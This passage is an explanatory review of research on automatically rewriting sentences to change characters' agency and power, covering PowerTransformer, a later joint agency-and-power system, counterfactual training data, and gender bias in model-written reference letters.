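### Comparison with two earlier systems

Ma and colleagues then compared PowerTransformer with two systems for controlling style. One uses backtranslation: it translates a sentence into another language to remove its style, then translates it back with a model trained on the target style. The other, PPLM, uses a classifier to adjust a language model's internal state as it generates text. They tested only changes from high to low agency and from low to high.

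| System | Reached target agency | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| PowerTransformer | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| PPLM | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Backtranslation did slightly better on agency. The test set had 549 sentences of these two kinds, so the difference is about 11 sentences and could easily be due to chance.

The system's output was also mostly useless. It rewrote "Allie was failing science class" as "do you want me ?" and "Darla wanted a soft drink" as "don 't take me a man". Both counted as successes because they scored high in agency under the lexicon, so a system can evidently do well on agency without preserving the meaning of the original sentence.

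These examples also help in interpreting the meaning scores. One system got a BERTScore of 0.83 even though it often ignored its input. The software's documentation, PyPI's *BERTScore* page, warns that good and bad examples get very similar raw scores when the program uses RoBERTa, a common choice of underlying model. The gap between 0.83 and 0.96 is therefore much more significant than its size suggests, while a difference between 0.95 and 0.96 is weak evidence of a real difference.

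PPLM kept the meaning partly because it left some sentences unchanged, such as one about a friend asking someone to watch a child. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PPLM, because the researchers had to adapt it from generating text to rewriting it.

### What human raters preferred

Because automatic scores can mislead in these ways, the researchers also had people judge the rewrites. Each system rewrote 100 test sentences for all three levels of agency. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw two systems' versions of the same sentence and chose the one that better matched the target agency and the one that better preserved the meaning. Three workers judged each pair.

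The workers preferred PowerTransformer on agency to both earlier systems and to its version without boosting. On meaning, they chose it over backtranslation every time, but the comparison with PPLM was closer. They marked 63% of the backtranslation outputs as gibberish, compared with 3% to 7% for the other systems. Yet backtranslation had scored slightly better than PowerTransformer on the automatic measure of fluency, which gives better scores to predictable text.

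Readers also preferred the unboosted version for keeping the original meaning. Both versions had a BERTScore of 0.96, so the metric did not reflect the loss of meaning that readers noticed. Someone who cares more about accuracy than about the 12 points that boosting adds to agency might reasonably turn the boost down or off.

The workers agreed with one another moderately well (alpha = 0.52), probably in part because Ma and colleagues used only workers who had passed a test of telling high-agency sentences from low-agency ones. The test makes careless answers less likely, but it also favors people who already share the researchers' idea of agency.

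Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared many automatic measures with human judgments in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*. They found that newer metrics and language models acting as judges were more informative than the measures usually applied to rewriting. They tested only changes of sentiment and the removal of toxic language, so their results may not carry over to agency.

### When rewriting changes the facts

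PowerTransformer rewrote "Allie was failing science class" as "allie was taking science class". The new sentence has a high-agency verb and all the other words are the same, but Allie is no longer failing. If she hires a tutor in the next sentence, the story no longer explains why.

The masking makes this kind of error likely. The model received something like "allie was ___ science class", with "failing" removed. Without boosting, it predicted "failing" again from the rest of the sentence. Boosting changed its prediction to a different verb, and nothing in the input indicated that the new verb was wrong.

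Mey's sentence also loses a fact, since pursuing a career is different from daydreaming about one, but she keeps her ambition, while Allie's problem disappears. A human editor could have written "Allie was fighting to pass science class", which gives her more agency and leaves her in trouble, but the editor would need to know the original verb.

The same problem occurs when the model is asked to lower agency. It changed "After the party I headed home" to "after the party i stayed home", so the narrator now seems to have hosted the party. But changing "a friend asked me to watch her two year old child" to "a friend needed me to" is a good edit, because the favor stays the same and only the friend's part in it changes.

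A fiction writer can often repair or accept a changed fact, but such changes are more serious in texts about real people. Stahl and colleagues warn that raising a person's agency could make a victim look like a perpetrator. If a news report says that someone "fell" from a balcony, a rewrite should not change the verb to "jumped" just to make it more active.

### The film-script trial

The researchers next applied PowerTransformer to film scripts, where the 2017 study had found that women had less agency. They used the narration from 767 scripts with 16,763 characters whose gender they could infer, 68% of them men. Women also had shorter parts, with an average of 41 verbs in the narration compared with 54 for men.

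The researchers' stated aim was to bring women's agency closer to men's. They rewrote only sentences that described women, always targeting high agency. High-agency verbs became more common for women, and low-agency verbs became less common.

They then ran the same kind of regression as the film study, controlling for each character's number of words, verbs and passages of narration. This time, a positive coefficient means that a character is more likely to be a man.

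| Measure | Original scripts | Revised scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High-agency verbs | 1.2 | −62.6 |
| Low-agency verbs | −0.3 | 8.7 |

Before the revision, male characters had more high-agency verbs and fewer low-agency ones than female characters with parts of the same length. The rewriting reversed both differences instead of eliminating them. The researchers present this as a success, and their project page, *Controllable Debiasing*, describes giving women "substantially more agency than male characters".

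The original coefficient of 1.2 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in high-agency verbs multiplies the odds that a character is a man by about 3.3. For a character with a 68% chance of being a man, this raises the chance to about 88%. The size of the new coefficient, −62.6, needs more care, because read the same way it would divide the odds by a 28-digit number, which makes no sense for film characters.

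Logistic regression produces coefficients this large when a measurement separates the cases almost perfectly into two groups. The cleaner the split, the larger the best-fitting coefficient, and if the split is perfect, no finite value fits best. After the revision, a character's verbs probably predicted the character's gender almost perfectly. Holding the total number of verbs constant inflates the coefficient further, because characters with the same number of verbs can't differ much in how many are high in agency. The new gap was certainly large, but not 52 times as large as the old one.

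### Aiming for equality

Women's scores overshoot men's because PowerTransformer rewrites one sentence at a time and has no information about the average agency score for women or men. If the researchers ask for high agency in every sentence about a woman, it will keep raising women's scores even after they pass the men's.

Suppose that 32 of a man's 54 verbs have high agency, or 59%, and 22 of a woman's 41 do, or 54%. (The totals are averages from the scripts, and the high-agency counts are invented.) An editor could raise her share to 59% by changing only two verbs. If PowerTransformer instead rewrote all 19 of her other verbs and succeeded 86% of the time, as it did on the story sentences, about 38 of her 41 verbs would have high agency, or 93%, and she would have few verbs left like "wait", "hesitate" or "want".

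Changing only two verbs would also let the editor choose which ones. If the plot needed Allie to fail science, the editor could keep that verb and replace one that didn't matter to the plot with a more active one. The editor could instead use the same system to lower some of the men's scores. Neither approach would give women more of the story, since rewriting verbs doesn't add characters or scenes.

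More recent methods try to prevent reversal by instructing a language model. *Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in language models, instructs the model to write a fair version of a stereotyped sentence without creating a reverse stereotype. This may stop a model from replacing "women are bad at math" with "men are bad at math". It can't prevent the problem in the film scripts, where each revised sentence could be reasonable and the imbalance appeared only in the total.

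Another of *Acmite*'s prompts includes an example that rewrites a scene between a rational male leader and an emotional female assistant as a discussion between people of no stated gender. This avoids reversing the roles, but it also removes the woman. It would be a poor solution for a film or a novel, where viewers or readers need to know who the characters are.

*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) comes closer to making equality the target. One language model writes a story about two characters, and another checks whether both take actions with consequences, get similar attention, and have varied emotions as well as strengths and weaknesses. If not, the first model revises the story, for up to three rounds. Comparing the two characters gives the revision a natural stopping point, which the film trial lacked. But the second model's judgment determines when a story counts as fair enough,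 so the balance of the result depends on that judgment. The researchers would need a different judge to find out whether the stories had improved.

### One lexicon for rewriting and scoring

PowerTransformer has a stronger form of the same weakness. It uses one verb lexicon to label the agency level of each training sentence, to choose which verbs to mask and which to boost, to check whether the output reached its target, and to score agency in the film trial. An accuracy of 0.89 therefore shows that the system is good at producing verbs with the requested label, but not that readers would find the characters more active.

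A rewriting system that used the lexicon would have the same problems with "smile" and with negation. It would count changing "Sarah waited by the door" to "Sarah smiled by the door" as a success, and it would try to fix "Sarah never waited for anyone", which already makes her sound independent.

The program doesn't track whose verb it is changing. In "Sarah watches as John waits", it masks verbs according to their labels, whether they belong to Sarah or John, so a revision meant to give Sarah more agency could give John more instead. This matters less in the short everyday stories than in film narration, because many sentences in the stories have only one character.

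The raters' judgments, a partly independent check, support the claim that PowerTransformer changes agency in single sentences from stories. For the film trial, nobody reports asking readers whether the women in the revised scripts seemed more active or whether the scenes still made sense. Scoring the scripts with the contextual classifiers described earlier might not settle the matter, because those classifiers learned from the same lexicon. PowerTransformer also did worse when Stahl and colleagues ran it on film summaries, reaching its target for only 54% of sentences.

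Researchers could fairly cheaply show people short scenes before and after rewriting, with the characters' genders hidden, and ask how active each character seems and what happens in the scene. The first question would test agency without the lexicon, and the second would catch changes to the events, like Allie's.

The *Controllable Debiasing* page calls the film trial a pilot study and says nobody should automatically rewrite a whole film without human supervision. It suggests using the system to offer alternatives to an author writing a story or script. Errors would do less harm there, because an author who knows that Allie is failing can reject "taking" and still use the suggestion for Darla.

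## Rewriting agency and power together

PowerTransformer can make a character more active, but it has no setting for how much power, or authority, she has. A footnote in *PowerTransformer* suggests adding power in future work. Stahl and colleagues took this up in 2022 with a system that rewrites for agency and power together, aiming for a chosen level of each. Readers preferred its sentences to PowerTransformer's, although the comparison favored the new system in several ways.

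PowerTransformer's developers mainly wanted to help authors revise their writing, while Stahl and colleagues wanted training data that would make language models less biased. Stahl's team did not train a model on the new sentences, and apparently nobody has since.

### Why agency alone isn't enough

Someone who begs for mercy, as in the earlier tribunal example, is active but has less power than someone who demands it. A program that selects verbs only for high agency could choose "begged" as readily as "demanded". It could raise a passive heroine's agency score by rewriting her scenes so that she pleads with other characters. The lexicon's agency and power labels are only weakly correlated, which suggests that verbs like "beg" aren't rare exceptions.

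Stahl and colleagues also object that PowerTransformer boosts every verb listed with the right label, whatever the sentence is about, even though a verb's connotation can change with its context. They expected that adding power labels to the old system would not be enough, so they changed how the program finds its verbs.

### From "prefers" to "chooses"

Their main example is "Hanna prefers to work on her terms", with high agency and high power as the target. The system rewrites it in five steps:

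1. Hide the main verb, which leaves "Hanna ___ to work on her terms".
2. Search a list of 8,751 verbs and keep those whose word vectors have a cosine similarity to "prefer" above 0.5.
3. Give each remaining verb, along with the sentence around the blank, to two classifiers. One labels the verb's agency in that sentence as high, neutral or low, and the other does the same for power.
4. Keep the verbs whose two labels match the target.
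5. Have a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's first GPT model write the sentence, and boost the verbs from step 4 as it does so.

The result is "Hanna chooses to work on her terms". Three levels of agency and three of power make nine possible target combinations. The model's input includes a marker for the combination the user wants.

Here is how the middle steps might treat four candidates (the similarities and labels are invented).

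| Verb | Similarity to "prefer" | Agency | Power | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choose | 0.65 | high | high | yes |
| want | 0.60 | low | low | no |
| agree | 0.52 | high | low | no |
| insist | 0.41 | not classified | not classified | no |

"Insist" would suit the target, but the similarity filter removes it before it reaches the classifiers.

The filter addresses the weakness that turned Allie's "failing" into "taking", because the old verb now determines which new verbs can get a boost. But words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, so "succeed" might well pass the filter as similar to "fail" and get a boost when the target is high agency.

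The new system is also better at handling sentences with two characters. It hides only the main verb, and the researchers chose sentences in which that verb's subject is a known character. In "Sarah watches as John waits", it would hide "watches" and leave "waits" in place.

The researchers set the boost to 10, compared with 5 in PowerTransformer. This multiplies a verb's odds against an unboosted word by about 22,000 instead of 148, so the model will nearly always use one of the boosted verbs if it can. It still favors the boosted verb that best fits the sentence. The quality of the rewrite therefore depends heavily on whether the classifiers select the right verbs.

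### How reliable the classifiers are

Each classifier is a fine-tuned copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Stahl and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on about 109,000 sentences for agency and 97,000 for power, taken from Wikipedia biographies, jokes and a collection of simple English sentences. They reserved a fifth of the lexicon's verbs for the test, so the classifiers had to label verbs that were absent from the training data.

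The researchers measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. For low agency, precision is the share of the verbs the classifier labels low that are in fact low, and recall is the share of low verbs that it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as the common one.

| Label | F1 for agency | F1 for power |
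|---|---|---|
| High | 0.841 | 0.805 |
| Neutral | 0.252 | 0.373 |
| Low | 0.430 | 0.417 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.507 | 0.532 |

A program that always predicted "high" would have a macro-F1 of 0.292 for agency and 0.274 for power. Field and colleagues' older method, retrained on the same data, reached 0.465 and 0.503. The new classifiers score higher than both, but they beat the older method by only a few points and are unreliable except on high agency and high power.

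Suppose that each classifier's precision equals its F1 and that the two make their mistakes independently. If the target is high agency and high power, about 68% of the verbs that pass both classifiers will actually have both (0.841 × 0.805). The share falls to about 18% if the target is low agency and low power, and to about 9% if both are neutral. These estimates are rough, because precision also depends on how common each label is among the candidates, but they are a reason to trust the step much more when it makes characters stronger than when it makes them weaker.

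Many of the mistakes are also serious. The paper says that the classifiers mostly confuse high or low with neutral, but the agency classifier labeled more than a third of low-agency cases as high, more than it labeled as neutral.

#### Labels that ignore the sentence

A more basic problem is that the classifiers learned from the film researchers' lexicon, which has one label per verb. If "push" has high agency in the lexicon, every training sentence with "push" is labeled high, even when the word is figurative. The test sentences are labeled the same way, so a classifier would have to give each verb the same label in every sentence to get a perfect score, as the lexicon already does.

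The scores therefore don't show whether the classifiers can recognize a change in connotation from one sentence to another, and their training didn't reward them for doing so. The sentence may still help them infer what an unfamiliar verb means.

The clearest benefit of the classifiers is that they can label verbs missing from the lexicon, which lacks at least three-quarters of the 8,751 verbs. The researchers listed the new verbs that the classifiers labeled most confidently, and most of the labels were sensible. The classifiers gave "extort" high agency and "succumb" low agency, and they gave "indict" high power and "heed" low power. They also gave "thrive" low agency, which the researchers call debatable.

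### The automatic test

Stahl and colleagues tested the system on sentences from film plot summaries. They selected 50,000, half about women and half about men, and used 35,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They looked up the verbs of the rewritten sentences in the lexicon to see whether they had the target labels, and used BERTScore to compare meanings.

| System | Reached target agency | Reached target power | BERTScore |
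|---|---|---|---|
| PowerTransformer | 0.544 | 0.353 | 0.908 |
| New system without classifiers | 0.464 | 0.495 | 0.931 |
| New system | 0.448 | 0.484 | 0.931 |

The version without classifiers looks up the labels of similar verbs in the lexicon instead.

The new system scores clearly higher on power, but PowerTransformer could not have won this comparison because it had no power target. The researchers scored it as if it were aiming for the same level of power as of agency. Its score of 0.353 is close to the one in three expected by chance, so the result mainly confirms that changing a sentence's agency does little to bring its power to the same level, which supports the case for controlling both.

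PowerTransformer did better overall on agency, for which it had a target. The new system did better on high agency, reaching the target 80% of the time, so its lower overall score must come from neutral and low agency. If the researchers requested the three levels equally often, the new system reached those two only about 27% of the time on average. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to make women in a story more active, but it matters more for balanced training data, which would also need sentences with less active men.

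The paper doesn't report how often a rewrite reached both targets at once, although the system is designed to do this. If the two successes were independent, the joint rate would be about 22% (0.448 × 0.484), twice the 11% expected by chance with nine targets.

The similarity filter is probably the main reason that the new system preserved meaning better than PowerTransformer. When the researchers removed the filter, BERTScore fell from 0.931 to 0.903, slightly below PowerTransformer's. The filter also helped the system meet its agency and power targets, since without it agency accuracy fell to 0.407 and power accuracy to 0.459.

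### What readers preferred

The researchers then chose 450 test sentences, 50 for each of the nine targets. Six acquaintances of the team, all with academic degrees and advanced English, ranked the three systems' versions of each sentence. Three of them judged one half of the sentences and three judged the other. They ranked the versions separately on how well they matched the target agency, matched the target power and preserved the meaning, with 1 as the best rank. The table shows the average ranks, so lower is better.

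| System | Agency | Power | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerTransformer | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.15 |
| New system without classifiers | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| New system | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

The new system's figures for agency and power come from the paper's table, as its text swaps the two. Readers could give two versions the same rank, which is why the averages are below 2 overall. Both versions of the new system were significantly better than PowerTransformer on all three criteria. Pairs of readers agreed moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.41 for agency, 0.42 for power and 0.58 for meaning.

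The largest gap is in meaning, where readers ranked PowerTransformer's version last or tied for last 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the new system.

#### Was the comparison fair?

Readers did prefer the new system's rewrites, but this doesn't show that joint control was the reason. PowerTransformer had learned from short everyday stories, with sentences such as "Darla wanted a soft drink", while the new system had learned from film summaries, the kind of text used in the test. Summaries have longer and more complicated sentences. PowerTransformer repeated a pair of words in 18.9% of its rewrites here, compared with 1.5% in its developers' test on stories. Longer sentences repeat words more often, but much of the increase probably comes from the unfamiliar material.

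Gibberish also affects the other rankings. A reader ranking three sentences by how much agency they give a character will probably put last any sentence that becomes a string of repeated words.

The power ranking has the same problem as the automatic test. Agency and power had the same target level in only 150 of the 450 sentences. In the other 300, PowerTransformer had no information about the level of power the readers were looking for.

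Retraining PowerTransformer on the film summaries would be an easy way to make the test fairer. The version without classifiers gives some idea of the result, because it was trained on the same data as the full system. It achieves about three-quarters of the full system's improvement over PowerTransformer on agency and power, and nine-tenths of the improvement on meaning. But it also has power targets and the similarity filter, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training data alone.

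### Why readers and the lexicon disagree

PowerTransformer scored higher than the new system at reaching the target agency when measured with the lexicon, but readers judged the new system better. Stahl and colleagues suggest that the lexicon partly explains this disagreement because it can't score most of the verbs on the longer list. A sentence whose verb isn't in the lexicon counts as a failure, even if the verb conveys the target agency.

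That explanation is reasonable, but their own results suggest it accounts for very little. When they boosted only verbs from the lexicon, agency accuracy barely rose, from 0.448 to 0.452. If missing verbs were the main problem, accuracy should have risen much more.

They also point out that agency and power are subjective, and that readers may disagree with the lexicon's rating of a verb. One of their examples shows how large that disagreement can be. The original sentence says that Tristan "is ___ to flee to Cornwall", and the target is low agency with neutral power. PowerTransformer wrote "is forced to flee", and the new system wrote "is sensed to flee".

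A program that ignores the passive will presumably score Tristan as the one who does the forcing, although most readers would say that a man who is forced to flee has little agency. The paper presents "sensed" as the version that matches the target, but that version barely reads as English.

The two tests also disagree because they measure different things. The lexicon checks whether a sentence reached an exact level, while the readers only ranked three sentences against each other. A rewrite can rank first even if none of the three has the agency that the researchers asked for, so the ranks don't show how often the system succeeded.

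### Whether the classifiers helped

The classifiers are the most elaborate part of the system, but there is little evidence that they help. Removing them raised agency accuracy from 0.448 to 0.464 and power accuracy from 0.484 to 0.495. However, the automatic test favors this simpler version because the same lexicon is used to choose the verbs and to score the result.

The readers ranked the full system slightly higher than the simpler version, by 0.07 on agency, 0.08 on power and 0.04 on meaning. The paper reports no significance test between the two. They also differed in boosting strength (10 with classifiers and 8 without), and the simpler version could boost only verbs in the lexicon. If the readers' preference is real, it could come from the full system's larger choice of verbs rather than its use of context.

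Researchers could test directly whether the classifiers need context by having them label every verb on the list without its sentence, then running the system again. If the rewrites were just as good, the context would be unnecessary. Better still, researchers could ask people to label verbs in full sentences and train the classifiers on those labels. This might also improve the labels, since Field and colleagues found that people agreed more about sentiment when they judged sentences separately.

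### When a rewrite changes the event

The similarity filter keeps many rewrites closer to the original, but a rewrite can still describe a different event. The paper gives an example with the verb hidden: "Johnny, enraged with the way Joe and Jake treat Ginny, ___ them." The target is high agency and high power. The version without classifiers filled the blank with "attacks", and the full system used "defend".

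Both verbs make Johnny active and forceful, so both suit the target. But at most one can be faithful to the original, whatever the hidden verb was. If "them" means Joe and Jake, Johnny attacks the two men in one version and protects them in the other. The second makes little sense, since he is enraged at them at the start of the sentence. The full system also wrote "defend" where the grammar requires "defends".

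PowerTransformer did worse, with "hurt ginny, hurting them". Ginny, who was the victim in the original, is now apparently the one Johnny hurts.

This example also shows a limit of choosing a verb by its agency and power, which describe how strong Johnny seems but not whose side he is on. Rashkin and colleagues' original connotation frames recorded how a verb's agent and theme feel about each other, and a filter based on those labels might catch a switch from attacking to defending. Stahl and colleagues have no such check in their system, and they recommend that a person review its output where possible.

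### Counterfactual sentences as training data

Stahl and colleagues had large training sets in mind. An author can review every sentence of one film script, but doing so for a large training set is impractical. They call the rewritten sentences counterfactuals. A counterfactual changes one property of the original sentence, here the agency and power of its subject, and keeps the rest. If the training data contains "She accepted her future", the researchers would add a version such as "She chose her future", so that a model learns to associate women with both accepting and choosing.

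As a hypothetical example of how this might work, suppose that 60 of 100 sentences about women and 80 of 100 sentences about men have high agency, and the rest have low agency. For each sentence, we add a counterfactual with the opposite level of agency. If every rewrite succeeds, each group then has 100 high-agency sentences out of 200, so the gap disappears.

Suppose that 80% of the attempts to raise agency succeed but only 30% of the attempts to lower it do, and that failed rewrites keep their original level of agency. Women then have high agency in 67% of their sentences and men in 76%, so the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 9.

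The smaller gap in the training data is poor evidence that the rewriting works. Even if the program chose high or low agency at random, the added sentences would dilute the original imbalance and the gap would still fall to ten points. The rewriting should be judged by whether a model trained on the data writes differently, and whether it learns anything false from the new sentences.

The second danger is serious in texts about real events. A program that rewrites text to give people more agency could change "were forced to work" to "chose to work" in an account of slavery. A human editor would reject the change at once, but it could go unnoticed in a training set of thousands of sentences.

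#### The missing experiment

Stahl and colleagues say that they did not test the sentences as training data and so can't make claims about their practical benefit. They argue that earlier research has shown that counterfactuals reduce bias. But the research they cite changed the gender of the people in a sentence, not their agency or power, so its results may not apply to this kind of counterfactual.

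They also didn't measure a gender gap before and after rewriting, which PowerTransformer's developers did with film scripts. Their results are about individual sentences. Whether the system would narrow the gap between women and men in a collection of texts depends on which sentences someone chose to rewrite and what targets they set.

### Swapping genders instead

Swapping genders may be a better alternative. For every sentence in the training data, a program adds a copy in which "she" becomes "he", "king" becomes "queen" and so on. In the example above, both groups would then have 140 high-agency sentences out of 200. This would reduce the gap to zero without a lexicon or a classifier, and every sentence would keep its original verb.

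A gender swap balances power in the same way, along with every other property a verb may imply. It can produce sentences in which men give birth, as well as false statements about real people. But rewriting verbs can also produce false statements, so anyone who proposes rewriting as a source of training data should show that it works better than a swap.

Recent work on swapping also shows what can go wrong when a model learns from artificial sentences. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of swapped text. The first was a collection of news commentary with the gendered words exchanged. For the second, a larger language model rephrased each swapped sentence and added context to make it more natural. The researchers then removed the 30% of the rephrased sentences whose meaning was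 most uncertain under the smaller model they were about to train.

Here are the results for GPT-2. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped association to its opposite, so 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful association to a meaningless one.

| Training | Stereotype score | Language score |
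|---|---|---|
| None | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Simple swap | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Swap with added context | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Both kinds of training cut the stereotype score's distance from 50 by roughly half. The simple swap lowered the model's language score by almost eight points, while the more natural sentences lowered it by about two. For BERT, the simple swap lowered the language score by more than 11 points and the more natural sentences by about one, but neither reduced the stereotype score by much. The more natural sentences lowered it only from 59.95 to 57.75.

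If training on grammatical sentences with a few swapped words can damage a model that much, training on sentences like "Tristan is sensed to flee" could damage it more. Anyone who trained a model on agency and power counterfactuals would have to check its general language ability as well as its bias.

Gender-neutral wording is another option. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) describes a training set made by replacing gendered words with neutral ones. The researchers began with a varied collection of about 250 million words, cut it to 50 million tokens, and kept only the lines that contained a replacement. This saves computing time, since a model can't learn the new wording from unchanged lines. But a neutral noun doesn't give a character more agency. She is just as passive in "The performer waited to be discovered" as in "The showgirl waited to be discovered".

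None of these training experiments measured agency or power in the stories a model writes after training. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of one model, one on agency and power rewrites, one on gender swaps, and one on the unaltered sentences. They could then generate matched stories with each copy and ask readers how active and how powerful the characters seem. The copy trained on unaltered sentences is essential because any further training on film summaries could change how a model writes about women and men.

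### Other ways to rewrite agency

Other methods rewrite sentences to change their agency but don't control power. *Mix and Match* (2022) needs no new training for the task. It combines scores from existing models and the agency lexicon, and searches for a version of the sentence that does well on all of them. On short stories, replacing only verbs reached the target agency 65% of the time and changed about 0.9 words per sentence. When the program could change other words too, it reached the target 86% of the time but again moved further from the original, changing about 1.6 words per sentence.

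The evidence so far suggests that agency is one of the harder things to correct by asking a current language model to do the rewriting, which is probably how anyone trying this today would start. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, fairness instructions and the rounds of revision described earlier both reduced bias in the profiles that models gave to characters and in how the stories framed them. Bias in agency and roles was harder to reduce, partly because prompts could not easily control how often each character was the subject of a sentence.

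*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) studied a related task with news articles. A language model first turned 60 articles into 540 altered versions, with the facts unchanged and every edit recorded. Some edits added loaded words, some rearranged the information, and some altered agency, for example by making a different person the grammatical subject. Three recent models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, then had to identify the slant in each altered article and rewrite it with as little slant as possible.

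The models kept most of the facts, scoring about 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they reversed only 4% to 7% of the edits. For agency edits, DeepSeek reversed 6%, Qwen 8% and Kimi 9%. Even when the models correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, they left 93% of the edits in place. PowerTransformer failed in nearly the opposite way with Allie, changing the portrayal but losing the fact.

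The test was harder than the one for Hanna's sentence, though, because the models never saw the original articles and had to work out for themselves what to change. An editor who wants Hanna to have more agency and power can tell the model so. Agency also meant something slightly different in the news test, because the edits changed who was prominent in a sentence, not what a verb implied about that person. Liu's results therefore don't show that current models would fail to control agency and power together. To find out, researchers could give them Stahl and colleagues' film sentences with the nine targets written out in plain English, and have readers check whether each rewrite reached both target levels and still described the same event.

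## Agency in generated letters and applications, and selective rewriting

Two reference letters can both be positive and still favor one candidate over the other. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), by Yixin Wan, Kai-Wei Chang and four others, takes its title from two letters by ChatGPT, which described Kelly as warm and likable and Joseph as a natural leader and a role model. An employer looking for a manager would probably prefer Joseph's letter.

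The study found significant gender bias in letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, a smaller research model. It examined word choice, style and hallucination (claims that the prompt doesn't support). Wan and Chang (2025), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, later measured agentic and communal language in three kinds of document, then tried rewriting only the communal sentences. This lowered their bias score in six of nine tests, but the tests were small, and the rewritten letters can contain claims that nobody made.

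"Agentic" is narrower here than "high agency" in the verb lexicon, because its opposite is "communal" rather than "passive." "She set up free tutoring for forty students" shows a woman deciding and acting, but it could count as communal because it also describes a service to others. A text can therefore have a low agentic score without making someone look passive.

### Labeling whole sentences

The benchmark has 2,400 prompts for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for professor reviews. A typical prompt asks for a detailed reference letter for Emily, a 30-year-old White female chef. The researchers combined 40 names with 12 occupations and five ages for the biographies and letters, and combined the same names with 15 university departments for the reviews. The names cover women and men in four racial groups.

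Few people would state a candidate's race and gender so bluntly when asking for a letter. The models also sometimes repeated these details, as in a review that says Carmen brings a unique perspective to the classroom "as a Hispanic female professor". Sentences like this may account for some of the measured differences between groups.

To score the texts, Wan and Chang trained a classifier in four steps:

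1. They split Wikipedia biographies into sentences.
2. GPT-3.5 rewrote each sentence twice, once to sound achievement-oriented (agentic) and once to sound social or service-oriented (communal).
3. Two people labeled the results without having to accept GPT-3.5's intended label, and the majority decided. This left 3,724 sentences.
4. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 2,979 of them and tested it on 373.

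The classifier labeled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly. Its accuracy is probably lower on ordinary letters, because the test sentences came from the same GPT-3.5 prompt as the training sentences. It also has no neutral label, so it must label "Please contact me with any questions" as either agentic or communal.

#### The case against word matching

Wan and Chang argue that word lists miss much of what makes a text sound agentic. In their example, two biographies clearly differ in agency, but neither contains any listed words, and sentiment analysis software rates both as positive. The bedtime-story study supports their argument, since its count of agentic words poorly predicted which stories readers found more agentic.

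Their main evidence is less convincing because the published scores for word matching are exactly what a program would get by calling every sentence communal. Matching words from lists that Stahl and colleagues had released was right for only 46.65% of the test sentences, which is worse than guessing. The share of test sentences that were communal is the same (174 of 373).

The word-matching program apparently gave every sentence the same label, perhaps because it found no listed words and fell back on a default. The lists, as the researchers applied them, were therefore useless on these sentences, but this result doesn't show how often the label is right when a sentence does contain a listed word.

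### From sentences to a gap between groups

The benchmark first calculates a gap for each group, which is the average percentage of agentic sentences minus the average percentage of communal ones. Suppose that 6 of 10 sentences about men are agentic and 4 are communal, while 4 of 10 sentences about women are agentic and 6 are communal. The men's gap is 60 − 40 = 20, and the women's is 40 − 60 = −20, so the gaps differ by 40 points.

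Men have only 20 percentage points more agentic sentences than women. The gap sounds twice as large because each sentence that changes label adds to one side of the subtraction and takes away from the other.

The bias score is the variance of the groups' gaps. For two groups, this is half the squared difference, so the example scores 40² / 2 = 800. Halving the difference to 20 points would cut the score by three-quarters, to 200, which makes changes in the score look more dramatic than changes in the texts. The variance also doesn't show which group the texts favor.

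### What the models wrote

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 (the ChatGPT model in this study) and small versions of Mistral and Llama 3. They also scored existing biographies and student reviews written by people. This table gives the percentage of agentic sentences for men, then for women.

| Writer | Biographies | Professor reviews | Reference letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.9 / 63.8 | 78.8 / 77.8 | not tested |
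| ChatGPT | 42.5 / 38.3 | 36.1 / 32.8 | 57.9 / 53.3 |
| Mistral | 57.9 / 52.5 | 43.6 / 39.5 | 53.1 / 47.7 |
| Llama 3 | 56.3 / 52.0 | 41.4 / 35.7 | 60.2 / 55.5 |

Every model used a higher share of agentic sentences for men than for women in every kind of text, by 3 to 6 percentage points. In a letter of ten sentences, that is about half a sentence. Men had the higher share in all 36 comparisons between men and women of the same race, which covered three models, three kinds of text and four racial groups.

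Wan and Chang conclude that language models are more biased than people, but only the professor reviews clearly support this. In the biographies, the gap was larger in human-written texts than in those by ChatGPT and Llama 3. For reference letters, they found no public collection of human-written letters, so they used model-written letters from the 2023 study instead.

Even the comparison of reviews is doubtful. The classifier labeled nearly 80% of the sentences in students' reviews agentic, but only about 40% of those in the models' reviews. Students may write that differently, but part of the gap may also arise because they write a lot about exams and grades, and the classifier has to give such sentences one of its two labels even if neither fits.

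The prompts for the stand-in letters included a paragraph about each person's career and life. In these letters, the difference between the gaps for men and women was 4.6 points, about half of what the three models produced from a name, age and occupation. A model with real achievements to report may rely less on stereotypes, but this is only weak evidence because the models and prompts weren't the same.

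#### Race, and race with gender

The bias scores below are averaged over the three kinds of text. The combined score compares eight groups, such as Black women and Asian men, and the overall score is the average of the other three scores.

| Model | Gender | Race | Combined | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 | 34.4 |
| Mistral | 52.0 | 28.7 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 74.1 | 56.8 |

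All three models' reference letters had the highest share of agentic sentences for White people and the lowest for Black people. The pattern was less regular elsewhere; ChatGPT's biographies, for example, were most agentic for Asian people.

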